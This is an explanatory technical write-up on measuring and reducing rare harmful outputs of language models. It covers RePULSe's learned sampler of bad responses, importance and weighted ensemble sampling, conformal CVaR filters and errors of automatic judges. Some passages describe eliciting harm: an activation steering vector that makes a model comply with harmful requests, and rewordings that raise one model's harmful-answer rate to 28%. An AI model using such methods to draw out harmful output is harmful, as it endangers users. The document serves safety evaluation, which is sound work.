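σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)), with β negative

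The exponential gives more weight to low-reward responses, while π(y|x) keeps the sampler close to text the policy might write. If a policy's responses to a prompt score −7 once in 10,000 and 3 otherwise, the bad response makes up 69% of the target distribution at β = −1. The experiments generally worked best with β between −5 and −30, where the bad response in this example would make up almost all of the distribution.

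Sampling from σ exactly is impractical. RePULSe instead draws several responses from q and gives each one the weight

π(y|x) · exp(βr(x, y)) / q(y|x)

scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to 1. The weighted responses stand in for draws from σ. The policy then moves in the direction

E_π[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)] − c · E_σ[∇log π(y|x)]

The subscripts show which distribution the responses come from. The average over π is ordinary reward training, where b is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The average over σ makes bad responses less likely. Its strength, c, usually worked best at 0.1 to 0.2.

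The sampler trains on the same weighted responses by minimising KL(σ ‖ q). This penalises it for missing any common kind of bad response, whereas minimising KL(q ‖ σ) would let it produce only one kind.

An earlier version of the policy update compared each bad response with the average of the bad responses. This made the least bad ones more likely, and the policy soon learned to write low-reward text. RA-RLHF's shortcut of running PPO on the worst responses could cause the same problem.

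RePULSe's objective is less new than its sampler. The gradient of entropic risk is (1/β) E_σ[∇log π(y|x)], so the update above maximises, for each prompt,

average reward + c|β| × entropic risk at β

Each prompt has its own σ, so angry messages can't crowd out wrong doses as they can in RA-RLHF. But on a prompt with no harmful responses, σ concentrates on responses that are merely poor. In the experiments, the sampler's answers to harmless prompts drifted towards nonsense.

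### Average reward against bad responses

In a toy experiment, the small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with two tokens, and the researchers calculated the exact probability of it producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model had almost stopped producing such words. RePULSe continued to lower it and reached a much lower final level, with nearly the same average reward. Without a drift penalty, though, typical completions became "member member".

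The main experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some harmful and some ordinary:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Responses per batch | 250 | 80 |
| Reward that counts as bad | Below −5 | Below −7 |
| Test responses per training run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws two sets of responses at each step, so the other methods got twice as many policy updates to equalise the computation. On Llama, RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average reward (after the drift penalty) and the share of bad responses. On SmolLM, it did so only among the policies with the fewest bad responses. Some trade-off is unavoidable once training has converged, because the policy with the best penalised reward still gives some bad responses and reducing them further must lower that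 reward.

RePULSe's baselines are unusually well chosen. One is ordinary training with a heavier penalty for bad responses, a comparison missing from most work on risk-sensitive methods. Another keeps RePULSe's objective but draws the bad responses from the policy itself. RePULSe outperforms this version, which suggests that the learned sampler improves the results.

However, the failures may not have been very rare. The researchers also measured CVaR at 0.01% for SmolLM and 0.3% for Llama, levels they chose so that the tail would contain responses about as bad as those below the thresholds. At a rate of 0.3%, about one in five batches of 80 contains a failure even without a special sampler. At 0.01%, failures are scarce in training batches, and a test of 50,000 responses contains only about five.

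The RePULSe experiments used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies, and a strong drift penalty brought training close to convergence. With a weaker penalty, baselines with twice as many updates did far better than RePULSe. The sampler also has to find some failures before it can learn to produce more, so it may have few to learn from when a model starts out very safe. For a capable model, the sampler would itself be dangerous if someone stole it.

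### Estimating how often failures happen

A model like q can produce failures on demand, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. Importance sampling makes the connection by averaging

[π(y|x)/q(y|x)] · 1{y is harmful}, with y sampled from q

If q gives a harmful answer half the time and π gives it once in 10,000 times, each occurrence in q's samples counts as 1/5,000, and the average over all the samples is 1/10,000.

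Angell and colleagues build q without training it, by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations that makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses at intervals, groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end badly, and continues about the same number from each group. If 5 of 100 partial responses look suspicious, it continues 50 copies from that group with a weight of 0.001 each, and 50 from the rest with a weight of 0.019 each. The estimate is right on average no matter how poor the grouping is.

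The gain was modest. On one prompt for a small story-writing model, the best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Estimates from separate runs still varied by ±0.002%, more than the toxicity rate of about 0.0012%.

Weighted ensemble sampling had a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changed. On another prompt, the researchers lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure, which raised the true failure rate from 0.004% to 0.029%. When they reused the old samples, two methods with learned samplers underestimated the new rate by about 60%, because those samplers had learned to produce the original kind of failure. The better versions of weighted ensemble sampling were within about 2% of the new rate. RePULSe's sampler is likely to miss harms that its reward model doesn't penalise in the same way.

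### Tying automatic scores to human ratings

All these estimates count the responses that an automatic judge classifies as harmful. Conformal tail risk control, the output filter that Chen and colleagues presented at ICML in 2025, instead uses human ratings to set its cut-off.

The developer collects several responses to each of n calibration prompts, and people rate the harm in all of them. For a cut-off λ, let h_λ(x) be the worst human rating among the responses to x whose automatic score is below λ, or zero if there are none. The upper confidence bound on the tail is

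CVaR_α(h_λ) + t · SD[max(h_λ, v)]/(α√n)

Here CVaR and the standard deviation SD are computed from the n calibration values, v is their (1 − α)-quantile, and t is 1.64 for 95% confidence. The developer raises λ as long as the bound stays within the target. Raising λ can only admit more responses, so h_λ never falls, and the developer doesn't need to correct for trying many cut-offs.

Under the theorem, enough calibration prompts give at least a 95% chance that the true CVaR of the human ratings is within the target. The theorem assumes that the mix of prompts doesn't change, that the ratings are bounded and vary continuously, and that the automatic scorer was trained on separate data. Ratings on a five-point scale would not meet the continuity condition. The theorem also doesn't provide the finite-sample guarantee promised in the paper's introduction.

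The system also has to decline to answer if none of its allotted attempts passes. If it kept sampling until one did, it would answer prompts that the calibration had counted as refusals, and therefore as harmless.

In their toxicity experiment, Chen and colleagues set CVaR targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. With their method, the measured CVaR came closer to the target than with two older bounds. Those bounds hold for finite samples but are more conservative, so the new method needed fewer attempts per answer.

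The smallest tail in the experiment was 10%, which is wide for rare failures. With ratings capped at 1, a failure on one prompt in 10,000 adds at most 0.001 to CVaR at 10%, so a system with that failure could still meet a target of 0.15.

An earlier method used similar bounds to choose between system prompts, the instructions a developer places before each user's message. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) required 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's responses would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. Of 20 candidate prompts, the one with the most helpful responses broke this limit on new data, but the most helpful prompt that had passed the check stayed within it. Because the limit is on VaR, it doesn't restrict how toxic the other 7.5% of responses can be.

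### When users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts

A change in the mix of prompts can affect the tail much more than the average. If the calibration data lacks the kind of prompt that makes up a share ε of users' prompts, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 can rise by at most ε, but CVaR at α can rise by ε/α. If 2% of prompts are unfamiliar, for example, CVaR at 10% could rise from 0.15 to 0.35.

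Rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to get round its safety training. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times in this way. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

Zollo and colleagues offer a correction for developers who have examples of the new prompts but no ratings for them. A classifier learns to distinguish the calibration prompts from the new ones, and its output is used to estimate how much more common each calibration prompt would be in the new setting. The method then keeps calibration prompts in proportion to that estimate. On prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers, median toxicity was 0.00083. The uncorrected bound was too low,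 at 0.00078, and the corrected one was valid but very loose, at 0.0154.

A tail measure would be harder to correct than a median. If some kinds of prompt are 50 times more common than they were in calibration, the method keeps about one calibration prompt in 50. A set of 6,000 prompts shrinks to about 120, which leaves only about 12 in the worst 10%. The correction also can't help with attacks that nobody has collected yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small tests to the scale of deployment, also relies on future queries resembling past ones.

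Another approach adjusts the cut-off during use and makes no assumption about where prompts come from. In the method from Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, the system observes the harm C of each response and calculates

η + max(C − η, 0)/α

where η is a threshold that also adapts. If the result is above the target, the cut-off becomes stricter, and otherwise it loosens. The CVaR of all responses so far then ends up at or below the target in the long run, even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

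This requires a harm rating for every response, and it reacts only after harm has occurred. The proven margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. For CVaR at 10% on a scale from 0 to 1, bringing that margin below 0.1 takes roughly 100,000 responses.

### Why scoring errors matter most in the tail

If the worst 1% of responses have a harm score of 10 and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.1 and CVaR at 5% is 2. A scorer that misses half of the harmful responses lowers the average by 0.05 but CVaR by 1. Small errors in the scores of responses well below the tail threshold don't change CVaR.

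False alarms are just as troublesome when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be far better than the cost models that Dai and colleagues trained. If 100 of a million responses are harmful, the judge flags 90 of them and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured failure rate is then 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.01%, and eliminating every harmful response would lower it only to 0.1%.

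Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. With 10,000 answers per request, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would by itself make 63% of requests appear to produce harm. Olmo's result was 17.9%, which suggests a lower false-alarm rate on its answers, at most about 1 in 50,000 if the rate was the same for every request. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of Llama's 74%, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

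Training on the tail further magnifies errors in the reward model. At β = −10, a reward that is one point too low multiplies a response's weight in RePULSe's target by about 22,000. The sampler will favor responses that the reward model wrongly scores low, and miss a confident, wrong drug dose that it scores high.

A scorer's overall accuracy is a poor measure of such errors because most responses are harmless. Human review helps, but the rarity of harmful responses limits it too. Reviewers can check everything the scorer flags and remove the false alarms, but the missed failures are among the responses it didn't flag. If reviewers read 3,000 of those and find nothing harmful, up to 1 in 1,000 could still be harmful, which is ten times the failure rate of 1 in 10,000.
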